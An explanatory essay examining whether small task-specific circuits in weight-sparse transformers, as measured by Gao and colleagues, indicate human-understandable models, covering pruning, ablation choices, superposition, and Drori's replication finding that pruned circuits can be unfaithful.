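# Two definitions of interpretability: compact task-specific circuits and human understandability

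## Circuits, and two meanings of "interpretable"

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, as the study of a neural network's inner computations with the aim of "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Researchers in this branch may call a network "interpretable" because the part of it that performs some task is small, or because a person can understand how the network performs the task.

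A small example shows the difference. In Python, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind, so a language model trained on Python code has to predict the right closing mark. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) isolated the part of one such model that does this, a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges. A program can produce that count without anybody looking at the circuit, and anyone can check it. The researchers also gave an explanation that a programmer can follow and use: the circuit detects the opening mark, classifies it as single or double, and copies the class to the place where the text ends.

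Knowing how many nodes a circuit has does not explain how it works. Someone could have a complete diagram of the 12 nodes, know that the task needs nothing else, and still not know what any of them represents. Conversely, a circuit with several hundred edges could be easy to understand if it repeated one simple pattern many times.

### The parts of a circuit

The models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities using only arithmetic on two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights set how strongly one unit influences another, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the units' values on a particular input, so they change from token to token. Training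 adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Task loss is the same measure on one narrow task, such as closing quotation marks.

At each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each slot in the list is a residual channel. Every layer reads from some channels, computes something, and adds the result back into some channels. Each neuron works at a single token, where it takes a weighted sum of channels, applies a simple nonlinear function, and writes the result back. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" at the current token, compares it with "keys" at earlier tokens, and brings over a weighted average of the "values" stored there, with most of the weight on the best matches. This is how the type of the opening mark is carried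 from the start of the text to its end.

In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, describes an alternative network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Gao and colleagues trained such weight-sparse models by forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

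A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim performs one task. Gao and colleagues use very small nodes. Each is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. One neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges. Other researchers use whole attention heads as nodes, so a node count means little unless the reader knows how big each node is.

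Some definitions of a circuit require it to be small. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the whole field by human understanding, then a few paragraphs later describe circuits as the minimal subgraphs of a network responsible for a given task. It is easy to confuse being minimal with being understandable to humans.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues prune the model, searching for the smallest set of nodes that keeps task loss below a target when all other nodes are ablated, or switched off. Zero ablation sets a node's value to zero, while mean ablation freezes it at its average, taken here over the pretraining data. Suppose a neuron's activation stays close to 5 on all text, and later layers have adjusted to that. Setting it to zero gives those layers an input unlike anything in training, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the information the neuron carried. Freezing it at 5 removes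 only the information in its variation. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) gives this mismatch with training as one reason to prefer mean ablation. In its experiments on string-editing tasks, the two methods agreed closely for operations with two arguments and disagreed for operations with one.

A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the full model does. Researchers usually measure it by ablating everything outside the circuit and observing how the output changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists two more values that researchers substitute for a node's own: random noise and the node's value on some other input. Whatever the method, the result has a narrow scope because a circuit concerns one task on one distribution of inputs, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim,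 2026) points out. The same weight can also take part in many circuits.

### Why neurons are hard to read

A feature is a pattern in a network's activity that represents something, such as "inside a quoted string". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they carry several features, so understanding a circuit takes more than labelling each neuron with one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

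The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions (in a layer of neurons, more features than neurons). Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In that setting the vector of activations is a sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and wᵢ is the direction in activation space that the network uses for it. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. When d is larger than m some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference does limited damage if the features are sparse, that is, if each is absent from most inputs, because then the overlapping ones seldom occur together.

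The smallest case has two features and one dimension. If neither feature is ever negative, both can be stored as the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Then max(h, 0) recovers f₁ and max(−h, 0) recovers f₂ unless both features are present, which happens on 1 input in 10,000 if each occurs independently on 1 input in 100. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that, for two features in one dimension, the share of information lost by a nonlinear readout of this kind approaches zero as the features become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

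Mixed neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that the features may have perfectly separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. It is also uncertain how far the toy results carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise, but were much less sure about the geometry they had found.

A common way to undo the mixture is to train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network with one wide hidden layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes collecting a language model's activations, training the autoencoder on them so that its weights form a dictionary of features, and then interpreting the entries. The autoencoder represents each activation vector with a few active units, called latents, out of many, and reconstructs the vector from those few. Researchers hope that each latent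 matches one feature, but the reconstruction loses information. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Shi and colleagues raise a second worry, which bears directly on the two meanings of "interpretable". They warn that a feature may have an excellent description in words even though the network doesn't use it.

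*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that one can see a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger, hypothetical network with one concept per neuron. Gao and colleagues use weight-sparse training to try to produce something closer to that larger network directly, reasoning that a neuron with few connections has little opportunity to spread a concept over many channels. They partly succeeded, but in their circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

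### An older vocabulary

Both meanings of "interpretable" are older than this research. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated explanations made after the fact, which may be informative without revealing how a model works, from transparency, which he divided into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

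Simulatability, in its strictest form, means that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Given the input and the parameters, the person could step through every calculation in reasonable time. Interpretability in this sense depends on size, so Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that "size" is ambiguous, since a huge decision tree may need only a short path from root to leaf for any single input.

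Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree, for instance, might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned that such explanations can be fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model's inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

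Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep learning has no such guarantee. The term's meaning has since shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps all three of Lipton's labels but applies this one to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be examined, which arguably includes any network with published weights.

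Circuit size corresponds to simulatability, since a person can work through nine edges by hand but not a million. However, Lipton meant simulating the entire model, whereas here a person could simulate only one circuit, for one task, with the rest of the model frozen at its averages. A more serious problem is that a person can simulate a circuit without understanding it. They could carry out the nine multiplications and get the right quotation mark every time without learning that the task involved quotation marks. They would lack decomposability, which here means knowing that one channel detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double.

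Human-understandability requires both that knowledge and a grasp of how the parts combine. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

Neither sense of "interpretable" implies algorithmic transparency. Gao and colleagues found a bug in the schedule that makes some of the weights sparse during training, but left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse.

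None of this provides a way to measure simulatability or decomposability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no set protocol for either and used a survey. People answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and further questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. Simulatability is then the rate of correct predictions. It can be measured for explanations as well as whole models, by testing how well someone who has the explanation predicts the output.

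Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, approached the matter from the side of evaluation. Their scheme has three kinds:

- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. A formal quantity, such as sparsity or the depth of a tree, serves as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation puts people to work on simplified tasks. They might see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would change the output.
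- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts people to work on the real task, for instance doctors who diagnose patients with the system's help.

Counting a circuit's edges is functionally-grounded evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that showing one method gives sparser models than another is evidence about interpretability only if experiments with people have already shown that sparsity is the right thing to reward. They suggest it might not be, because an explanation consists of "cognitive chunks", the basic units a person has to take in, and the form, organisation and interactions of these chunks matter as well as their number. A circuit of twelve nodes that each detect one recognisable thing may be easier to understand than a circuit of twelve polysemantic nodes, although both are the same size. Sharkey and colleagues have a similar doubt about the sparsity of autoencoder latents, and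 accept that there may be no sufficient proxy for interpretability.

Testing human understandability requires one of the evaluations that involve people. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that research claims match the type of evaluation used. By that rule, someone who has counted edges may claim to have found smaller circuits, but needs further evidence to claim that people understand them better.

Gao and colleagues come close to conceding this. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and to check that people could make sense of their model's algorithms, they interpreted three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took roughly a day's work. They define interpretability as having compact task-specific circuits, and they list as a limitation that this definition "does not fully capture intuitive notions of interpretability". They say the manual work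 points to a stronger notion of human-understandability, which one could try to codify in an improved metric, but they do not propose such a metric.

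## Circuit size as a measure of interpretability

Gao and colleagues score a model by the average number of edges in the circuits that perform a set of simple tasks, and treat models with lower scores as more interpretable. They train a sparse model, prune it separately for each task, and count the remaining edges. Choices made at each stage affect the score.

### From training run to edge count

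The models are small GPT-2-style models, most with 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, trained on Python code that earlier OpenAI models wrote. After each training step, the researchers keep the largest entries in every weight matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. For example, if they kept two weights from a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, they would keep 0.9 and −0.7. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can become nonzero again if its update puts it back among the largest. The share of weights kept starts at 100 per cent and falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models).

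The quota fixes the number of nonzero weights, which Gao and colleagues write as L₀. They can then widen a model without adding connections, which leaves fewer per neuron. Widening in this way reduces the share of nonzero weights to about 1 in 1,000.

The quota does not apply to one component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. For each current token, the table adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues leave it dense because its meaning is simple (how likely one token is to follow another) and because it saves the rest of the network from storing this information. So they don't count size against a component that is easy to understand, but their interpretability score can't make the same allowance for a circuit.

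Each of the 20 handmade tasks is a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, a loop header continues with "in" if it is a "for" loop or a colon if it is a "while" loop. In another, the code opens a file for reading or writing, depending on the file's name. In a third, a variable is followed by ".add" if it holds a set or "+=" if it holds a string. The data come in pairs of prompts with opposite answers. In the set-or-string task, the two prompts differ only in the line that creates the variable.

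For each task the researchers then look for the smallest part of the model that can do it. They give every node i an adjustable parameter τᵢ and a switch mᵢ, which is 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. The node's activation xᵢ becomes

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)μᵢ,

where μᵢ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data, so turning a switch off amounts to mean ablation. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, so the result is one circuit for the whole task.

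Gradient descent sets the switches by minimising

task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on),

where c is a price per node. At c = 0.0001, the value from which the researchers start their search for good settings, dropping 100 nodes is worth a rise of 0.01 in task loss. A hard switch has a technical drawback, which is that a tiny change in τᵢ almost never flips it, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. When computing gradients, Gao and colleagues therefore treat the step as if it were a smooth S-shaped curve.

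After this optimisation, they adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15. If the loss is in natural-log units, like the paper's other losses, this corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent on the right answer, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. Giving each of the two answers a probability of 50 per cent would produce a loss of 0.69.

Circuit size can be measured by counting nodes and edges. A circuit with a single neuron, one input channel and one output channel has 3 nodes and 2 edges. Adding a second neuron that uses the same channels brings it to 4 nodes and 4 edges. The number of edges can grow much faster than the number of nodes. Ten neurons that all read from the same ten channels and write to the same ten other channels make a circuit with 30 nodes and 200 edges. If each neuron instead has its own single input and output channel, the circuit still has 30 nodes but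 only 20 edges.

Finally, Gao and colleagues average over tasks with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n edge counts. If three circuits have 9, 40 and 600 edges, the product is 216,000 and the geometric mean is its cube root, 60. The arithmetic mean is about 216, most of which comes from the largest circuit. The table shows how both averages change when one circuit shrinks by half, ignoring the fact that a circuit can't have 4.5 edges.

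| Edges in the three circuits | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 40, 600 | 216.3 | 60.0 |
| 4.5, 40, 600 | 214.8 | 47.6 |
| 9, 20, 600 | 209.7 | 47.6 |
| 9, 40, 300 | 116.3 | 47.6 |

With three tasks, halving any one circuit divides the geometric mean by the cube root of 2. With 20 tasks, it divides the mean by the twentieth root of 2, which lowers the score by about 3.4 per cent. This is sensible if proportional improvement matters, because no single hard task can dominate the score. But a model with circuits of 9, 40 and 600 edges gets the same score as a model with three circuits of 60 edges. Someone who had to read all three circuits might well prefer the second model, to avoid reading the 600-edge circuit.

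### What the measurements found

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that had the same pretraining loss, so the two predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

Part of this gap may come from how edges are counted. Nearly every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so almost every possible connection between a circuit's nodes counts as an edge. The pruning method removes only whole nodes, so it keeps every weight between two surviving nodes, even one too close to zero to make a difference. A sparse circuit with the same number of nodes would therefore have far fewer edges, whether or not its nodes were any easier to understand. Gao and colleagues say that it would be ideal to prune edges directly. The extra weights in the dense circuit are real, and a full account of the circuit has to deal with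 them, but the 16-fold figure still reflects both that sparse models need fewer nodes for a task and that those nodes have fewer connections.

The typical circuit is also much bigger than the 9-edge circuit for closing quotation marks, which Gao and colleagues chose for its simplicity and tidied by hand. They plot their sparse models' average circuit sizes on a scale marked from 512 to 4,096 edges.

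How the score changes with model size matters more for the method's future. If the total number of parameters stays fixed and L₀ falls, circuits shrink but the model gets worse at predicting code. Adjusting L₀ alone only moves the model along this trade-off, while widening the model improves the trade-off. With L₀ fixed, a wider model has both a lower pretraining loss and smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues explain that the wider model can represent everything the narrower one can and has more possible places for its connections, with fewer connections per neuron. Their plot covers models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly ten million to a billion total parameters.

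Training a model on more text lowers its pretraining loss but generally makes its pruned circuits larger. The researchers say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

A circuit's ability to perform its task alone is weak evidence about the full model, because pruning searches for exactly that property. Gao and colleagues therefore also froze the circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so in their terms the circuit is necessary for the task as well as sufficient. Because pruning doesn't optimise for necessity, this is a more independent check than the sufficiency result.

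This test rules out the possibility that pruning found a redundant route the model could do just as well without. It doesn't establish that every part of the circuit does what it seems to do. Any circuit for closing quotation marks must include some node through which the identity of the opening mark enters, and freezing that node alone might ruin performance, however wrong the rest of the circuit was.

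The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper by Gao and colleagues with its November 2025 abstract and a new lay summary. Neither text gives the 16-fold figure or defines the metric, so the listing neither confirms the figure or the definition nor indicates that either has changed.

### Does a small circuit imply an interpretable model?

OpenAI describes the purpose of the measurement as finding out how far the sparse models' computations are disentangled. The paper's argument for using circuit size takes one sentence, and it has this form:

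1. If a model is interpretable, it is easy to untangle.
2. If a model is easy to untangle, each simple behaviour has a compact circuit that works on its own.
3. So if a model is interpretable, each simple behaviour has a compact circuit that works on its own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the score relies on the converse, that a model with compact circuits is interpretable, which does not follow. Fit people tend to have a low resting pulse, but a drug that slows the heart can also cause one. The argument does support a negative test. If the smallest circuit for some trivial task has 100,000 edges, then by these premises the model isn't interpretable.

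A small circuit can be impossible to explain. For example, a neuron might read three channels a, b and c, compute 0.61a − 0.58b + 0.13c, and write to one output channel whenever the result is positive. This circuit has 5 nodes and 4 edges, and the formula describes it completely. But if all three channels are polysemantic, the formula doesn't show what the neuron detects.

The second premise is also open to doubt. A model that has memorised the capitals of 200 countries may need separate connections for each. Its circuit would be large but easy to understand as a lookup table. Gao and colleagues limit this problem by claiming compactness only for simple behaviours, but then the score is weaker evidence of how hard the model's other behaviours would be to understand.

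Circuit size can still be evidence of interpretability, even if it isn't proof. The more common small circuits are among interpretable models than among others, the stronger the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models are interpretable, and that 90 per cent of these have small circuits, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Then a model with small circuits has a 90 per cent chance of being interpretable. If a training method that forces models to have few connections raises the share of uninterpretable models with small circuits to 60 per cent, the chance drops to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. Small circuits are then weaker evidence of interpretability, just as a low pulse is poor evidence of fitness in someone who takes a drug that lowers it.

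Weight-sparse training acts directly on the edge count, so the worry applies to it. Gao and colleagues hope it also keeps concepts from spreading over many channels, but testing this requires empirical evidence other than edge counts.

The researchers report two other measurements that bear on interpretability, and they favor different levels of weight sparsity. Increasing weight sparsity makes activity in the residual stream sparser, with values that are usually near zero and occasionally large. The researchers regard sparse activity as closely related to feature quality, so this result supports the method. They also tested whether they could replace each node in a circuit with a two-valued switch without losing much performance. If a node only needs to be on or off, an explanation has to cover when it is on, but not how strongly. The models generally did better on this test with *more*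 nonzero weights, whereas circuit size improves with fewer. The results were noisy, and some nodes that fail the test still seem understandable. For instance, one takes three distinct values for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Still, if circuit size and performance on this test are both proxies for interpretability, a researcher who tunes L₀ has to decide which to rely on.

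### What the number depends on

The edge count of a given circuit is objective. However, the procedure that finds the circuit has several adjustable parts, and changing any of them can change the same model's score.

Circuit size depends most obviously on the choice of tasks. Each task is a choice between two answers, so the circuit for closing quotation marks only has to distinguish single from double. It doesn't have to detect that the string should end at this point. A circuit that had to pick the right token from the whole vocabulary would probably be larger. The selection of tasks also affects the average. Two of the 20 are versions of the set-or-string task, one with varying variable names and one with a fixed name, so tracking a variable's type has twice the weight of most other abilities. All 20 tasks are also simple. For complex behaviours in more capable models, Gao and colleagues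 expect "extremely large and complicated circuits" even on optimistic assumptions, because the nodes in their circuits are so small.

The target loss of 0.15 is a convention. Gao and colleagues find that they can make circuits as accurate as they like by allowing more edges. When they vary the target loss, the circuit sizes for the sparse and dense models spread across an axis marked from 256 to 65,536 edges, so an edge count is meaningful only alongside its target loss. The comparison between the two models is more robust, since the ratio of their circuit sizes stays near 16 across the range.

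The ablation method also has a large effect. Activation patching, an alternative to freezing a node at its average, gives the node the value it has on the other prompt in the pair. In early experiments, patching made good scores much easier to get but produced worse circuits. In the set-or-string task, for example, the variable's name differs between pairs but is the same for both prompts within a pair, so patching preserves information about the name. The circuit can then leave out the part of the model that copies the name, even though the model uses that part to solve the task. Mean ablation removes the information unless the circuit carries it.

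Causal scrubbing, a test of circuit explanations from 2022, is stricter than mean ablation. It requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on randomly chosen text without harming performance. Gao and colleagues found this requirement much harder to meet, so a score based on it would presumably be worse for the same model. They concede that their circuits fall short of the full standard. They defend mean ablation because it should err on the side of making circuits look too large, since putting a network in an unfamiliar state usually harms performance. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match what the model computes.

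The measured size also depends on the search, because nobody can try every subset of nodes. The reported circuit is only the smallest one the search found. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs with different settings for each combination of model and task, and the results were generally poor at first and improved greatly towards the end. Their method finds much smaller circuits than a simpler one that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. But it still leaves in some nodes that make almost no difference, which the researchers had to remove manually from the circuits they studied closely.

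So each edge count is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit. This is enough to show that a given model has a circuit of at most that many edges. The 16-fold ratio is less certain, because it divides one upper limit by another. The true ratio is below 16 if the search works better on sparse models than on dense ones, and above 16 if it works worse.

A smaller choice also affects the measured circuit size. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, meaning their probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough, so Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the outputs before measuring the loss. Without this correction, some circuits would need more nodes to reach the target. They say it is unclear whether the correction is principled in general. They also warn that numbers from different plots are difficult to compare because they ran their experiments at different times with slightly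 different settings.

### Small circuits in dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Some of this gap comes from immature software and from neurons that stop activating during training, and that part could shrink. Much of it comes from hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a matrix with a few nonzero weights in irregular places has no such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones. Their main hope is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size. They suggest that even one at the level of GPT-3 could help greatly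 in developing a general theory of cognition.

The models people use are dense, and a circuit in a specially trained sparse model may have no counterpart in them. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them. A bridge sits before each attention block and each block of neurons. It has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

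The researchers train the bridges to translate accurately between the dense and sparse models. They also train on hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other, so that the output matches that of the original dense model. Because L places to cross allow 2^L possible mixtures of dense and sparse layers, they train only on mixtures with a single crossing.

They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. For the quotation-mark task, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and moved a channel that represents the type of mark towards its value for a single quotation mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In another test, they gave the models a line of code ending in "return True", which a new line should follow, and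 moved a channel towards its value for "while True", which a colon should follow. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

These results suggest that the dense model has some version of the same features. They don't show that the dense model combines those features in a circuit of the same shape, which would be necessary for transferring an edge count from one model to the other. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they picked the channels by hand. They also have some broader evidence that the two kinds of model behave alike. Sparse models do badly on largely the same tokens as dense models, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But two models can do badly on the same tokens and still compute their predictions differently.

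*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no second model. It approximates a weight matrix W from a trained dense model as a product of two matrices, W ≈ AB, whose entries are mostly zero. This creates a layer of new units between A and B. Unit i reads from the few inputs where column i of A is nonzero and writes to the few outputs where row i of B is nonzero. Given a limit on the total number of nonzero entries, the method picks A and B to minimise the error on activations that the model produces on ordinary text. Finding the exact optimum is computationally infeasible, so the method alternates between improving A and improving B.

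To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the top k, and set the others to their averages. They measure sufficiency as the fraction of the decomposed model's margin for the right answer that remains after this pruning. If the margin is 4 before pruning and 3.6 afterwards, sufficiency is 0.9. For necessity, they set the top k units to their averages instead and measure how far the margin falls.

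Yan and colleagues also measure circuit size in edges, but their counts are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. They count every nonzero connection of a selected unit, whether or not the other end belongs to the circuit. The four main components of Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, of which the circuit uses 9, so it would have 41 edges under this rule. Yan and colleagues also take averages for ablation over examples of the task, whereas Gao and colleagues take them over general pretraining data. Ablating with task averages preserves anything that is constant across the task's examples, even if the circuit leaves it out, which can make circuits smaller.

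Yan and colleagues get clear results by their own criteria. They first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small and tested four tasks, including identifying the indirect object of a sentence and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. Their method reached the same sufficiency and necessity as two rival techniques with far fewer edges. One rival trains a substitute network with sparsely active units, and the other learns components that add up to the original weights. Their method needed a few thousand tokens of text to become accurate, while the rivals needed about a million. The pattern also held for one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. The circuits in these comparisons also had fewer units, so the advantage doesn't come only from giving each unit fewer connections.

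The comparison with weight-sparse training is less conclusive. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, and the accumulated errors gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The decomposition and fine-tuning used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model. Circuit sizes were similar on two tasks. On the other two, the decomposition's circuits passed the necessity test, but removing the sparse model's circuits did little or no harm.

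However, about a third of the weights in this sparse model were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues had also switched off the mild activation sparsity that Gao and colleagues use. The experiment shows that getting a moderately sparse version of GPT-2 takes much less compute with decomposition, but not that decomposition can match the very sparse models for which Gao and colleagues claim understandable circuits. Also, a fine-tuned replacement is no longer quite the model one set out to explain.

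Yan and colleagues looked at what six highly ranked units in a circuit for comparing numbers respond to. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or named entities. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and they acknowledge that efficient extraction is not complete understanding.

They also acknowledge that the decomposition isn't unique. Changing the starting point, the sample of text or the limit on nonzero entries can produce different units, and so a different circuit for the same behaviour in the same model. Two such circuits could have equally few edges but suggest different explanations, in which case edge count would be no basis for choosing between them.

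## When a small circuit misdescribes the model

A circuit can be small and easy to read but unfaithful, meaning that it describes the model incorrectly. In the definition of mechanistic interpretability given in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the algorithms that researchers extract should be both intelligible and faithful simplifications of the model's low-level details.

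A small circuit can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer for every n and is shorter and easier to grasp, but it doesn't describe what the program does. The difference matters when something interferes with the program. If a fault makes it skip the number 7, its answer for n = 10 drops from 55 to 48, and no part of the formula corresponds to the step that failed. A faithful circuit also isn't necessarily small or readable, since the full model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself.

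Researchers disagree about how faithful a circuit must be to the model it describes. In the online discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study of one circuit-finding tool, a commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the study's researchers replied that two models might both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn in school. Both would give the same answer on every input, but a circuit that described one would misdescribe the other. Testing a circuit on new inputs is enough to meet the commenter's standard, while the researcher's standard also requires intervening inside the model.

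### Drori's replication

The most direct challenge to the circuits of Gao and colleagues is *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which Drori wrote in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published in February 2026. He trained weight-sparse models on the SimpleStories dataset and pruned them on three tasks in English. In the first, the prompt gives a name and an action, and the model has to continue with "he" or "she". In the second, the prompt gives two names, as in "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", and the model has to continue with the pronoun for the first name, here "her". In the third, the model has to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

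The main result held up on both pronoun tasks, where the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did better than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. Drori counts nodes rather than edges, so the dense model's many nonzero weights cannot inflate its circuit sizes. The circuits also looked readable. For instance, one node in the two-name circuit was positive when the first name was female and negative when it was male, and it suppressed "him".

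Drori then looked for signs that the circuits were unfaithful and found several. The most striking came from a nonsense task, in which he changed the single-name prompts so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect a model trained on stories to contain a mechanism for this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95 per cent on the target word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

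Drori found the difference in size somewhat reassuring, but thought it worrying that any circuit could do so well on the nonsense task. A model with 10,000 nodes contains about 10^87 different sets of 30 nodes, and pruning searches for one that does the task, whether or not the full model computes anything similar. Earlier work that Drori cites found that similar masks perform well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights.

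This weakens Gao and colleagues' defence of mean ablation, which relies on the assumption that unfamiliar states usually harm performance. That assumption is plausible for an ablation picked at random, but pruning selects from an enormous number of ablations and keeps the ones that help performance.

The circuit for the ordinary single-name task worked differently from the full model. All its attention nodes belonged to one head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. It still moved the right information because the remaining value nodes were active on names and almost inactive on other tokens, so an average over all tokens mostly reflected the name. The circuit gives a clear explanation of the task, but it leaves out how the full model finds the name.

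Individual nodes also changed their meaning. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the original. Another tracked the gender of the first name at the end of the prompt, but only after pruning. In the punctuation circuit, a node separated questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the original. This can happen because pruning alters a node's inputs, so the same weights compute something else. A person who labels nodes by looking at the pruned model may therefore be labelling behaviour that pruning created.

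Drori's last experiment used the two-name task. The prompts for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well: give the pronoun for the first name, or give the opposite of the pronoun for the second. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model gets these same-gender prompts right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for mixed-gender prompts, so it cannot be relying on the second rule. Drori ran pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15, the same limit that Gao and colleagues use. Many of the 77 circuits almost never gave the right pronoun for same-gender prompts, which showed that they used the wrong rule despite their low task loss.

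Drori blames the pruning method and does not criticize weight-sparse training itself. He wants someone to find a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning so that the circuits score well on it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. Until then, the 16-fold figure comes from comparing circuits that may not be faithful.

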